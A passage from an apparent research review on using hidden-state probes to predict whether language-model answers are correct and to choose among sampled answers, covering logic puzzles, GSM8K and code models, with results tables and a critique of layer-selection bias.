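The study then used 1,164 new puzzles with a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including the length of its proof and which option was correct. It also ran similar tests on GSM8K and on a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. These are the AUROCs, with 95% intervals for the within-question results:

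| Test | Baseline, across questions | Hidden states, across questions | Both, across questions | Hidden states, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.71 (0.65 to 0.77) |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.67) |

Across questions, the hidden states added about 0.05 to the baseline for Ouro-RLTT on logic, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Within questions, they clearly contained information that difficulty can't explain. On the 73 held-out pairs of right and wrong answers, the probe ranked the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Only token confidence could help the baseline here, because the facts about a question are the same for both answers. On GSM8K and on the other model, the intervals include chance.

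The probe's result on logic puzzles may depend more on how early an answer reaches its conclusion than on whether it is correct. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. A simple classifier based on the words and letter sequences in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the information was also visible in the text.

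On questions where all the model's readable answers agreed, the probe still separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, so it was detecting more than agreement among the samples. But this can't help anyone choose among answers to such a question, because the readable samples all give the same one.

Information shared by every attempt at a question could still help in choosing an answer. In the same study, another kind of probe was used to predict which option the model would eventually give. On 155 answers that turned out to be wrong, it predicted the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model actually gave only 17% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, its predictions matched each answer's own option no better than chance. So it seems to have picked up the solution to the puzzle rather than the course of a particular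 attempt. A correctness score loses this information because anything shared by all the attempts goes into *d*. A probe that predicts an option keeps it, so a selector could look for a sample whose answer matches the prediction. The study didn't try this, and it would work only for questions with a fixed set of options.

### Choosing among four finished answers

The study's two selection tests used probes that read complete answers to logic puzzles. In the first test, described earlier, the probe did no better than a selector that used only surface features. On 26 of the 39 questions, every answer with a readable result was correct, so a selector only had to avoid answers without one.

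For the second test, the study resampled until every question had four readable answers, without checking whether they were correct. On the 32 test questions with both right and wrong answers, the results were:

| Selector | Correct choices out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 27 |
| Surface features only | 24 |
| Random choice (expected) | 20.7 |

The probe did better than random choice (p = 0.0086), so its *m* contained some useful information. It also did better than the surface features by 9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −6 to 25, which is equivalent to between two fewer correct choices and eight more.

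A probe could also have done well on this test just by picking the majority answer. On average, 65% of the four answers were right, so right answers were probably the majority on most questions. A harder test would use only questions like the one about Australia's capital, where most of the sampled answers are wrong.

### Passing and failing programs

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared attempts at the same programming problem that passed their tests with attempts that failed. They studied six diffusion language models, which fill in a sequence of masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. All six models had within-problem AUROCs above 0.5, with peaks between about 0.67 and 0.82.

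For a comparison with the models' own confidence, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of all the attempts at a problem from each attempt before training. This removes *d* entirely, so the probe has to learn from differences between attempts. They also ran the comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model:

| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Best confidence score |
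|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 (low token entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 (log-probability) |

The probe for DiffuCoder detected more than broad differences in style. Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and the probe distinguished versions that still passed the tests from versions that failed with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. But the model's own confidence ranked its attempts about as well as the probe did, so these results give little reason to think that the probe would choose better than confidence would.

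The choice of layer makes the probe look better than it is. Miglani and colleagues computed the AUROC at every layer and reported the highest, using the same attempts to choose the layer and to measure its performance. Each estimate contains some error, and the highest is likely to be too high. Suppose ten layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest estimate would average about 0.85. The errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real bias is probably smaller, but with only 19 problems it could easily exceed the probe's lead of 0.004 for DiffuCoder. The confidence scores benefited much less from this bias, since there were only a few to choose from. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe did worse than confidence even at its best layer.

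Choosing the layer on one set of problems and measuring the AUROC on another would remove the bias, as would fixing the layer in advance. In a further analysis of DiffuCoder, the probe on the best layer again scored 0.842, while the probe on the last layer scored 0.838, the same as token entropy.
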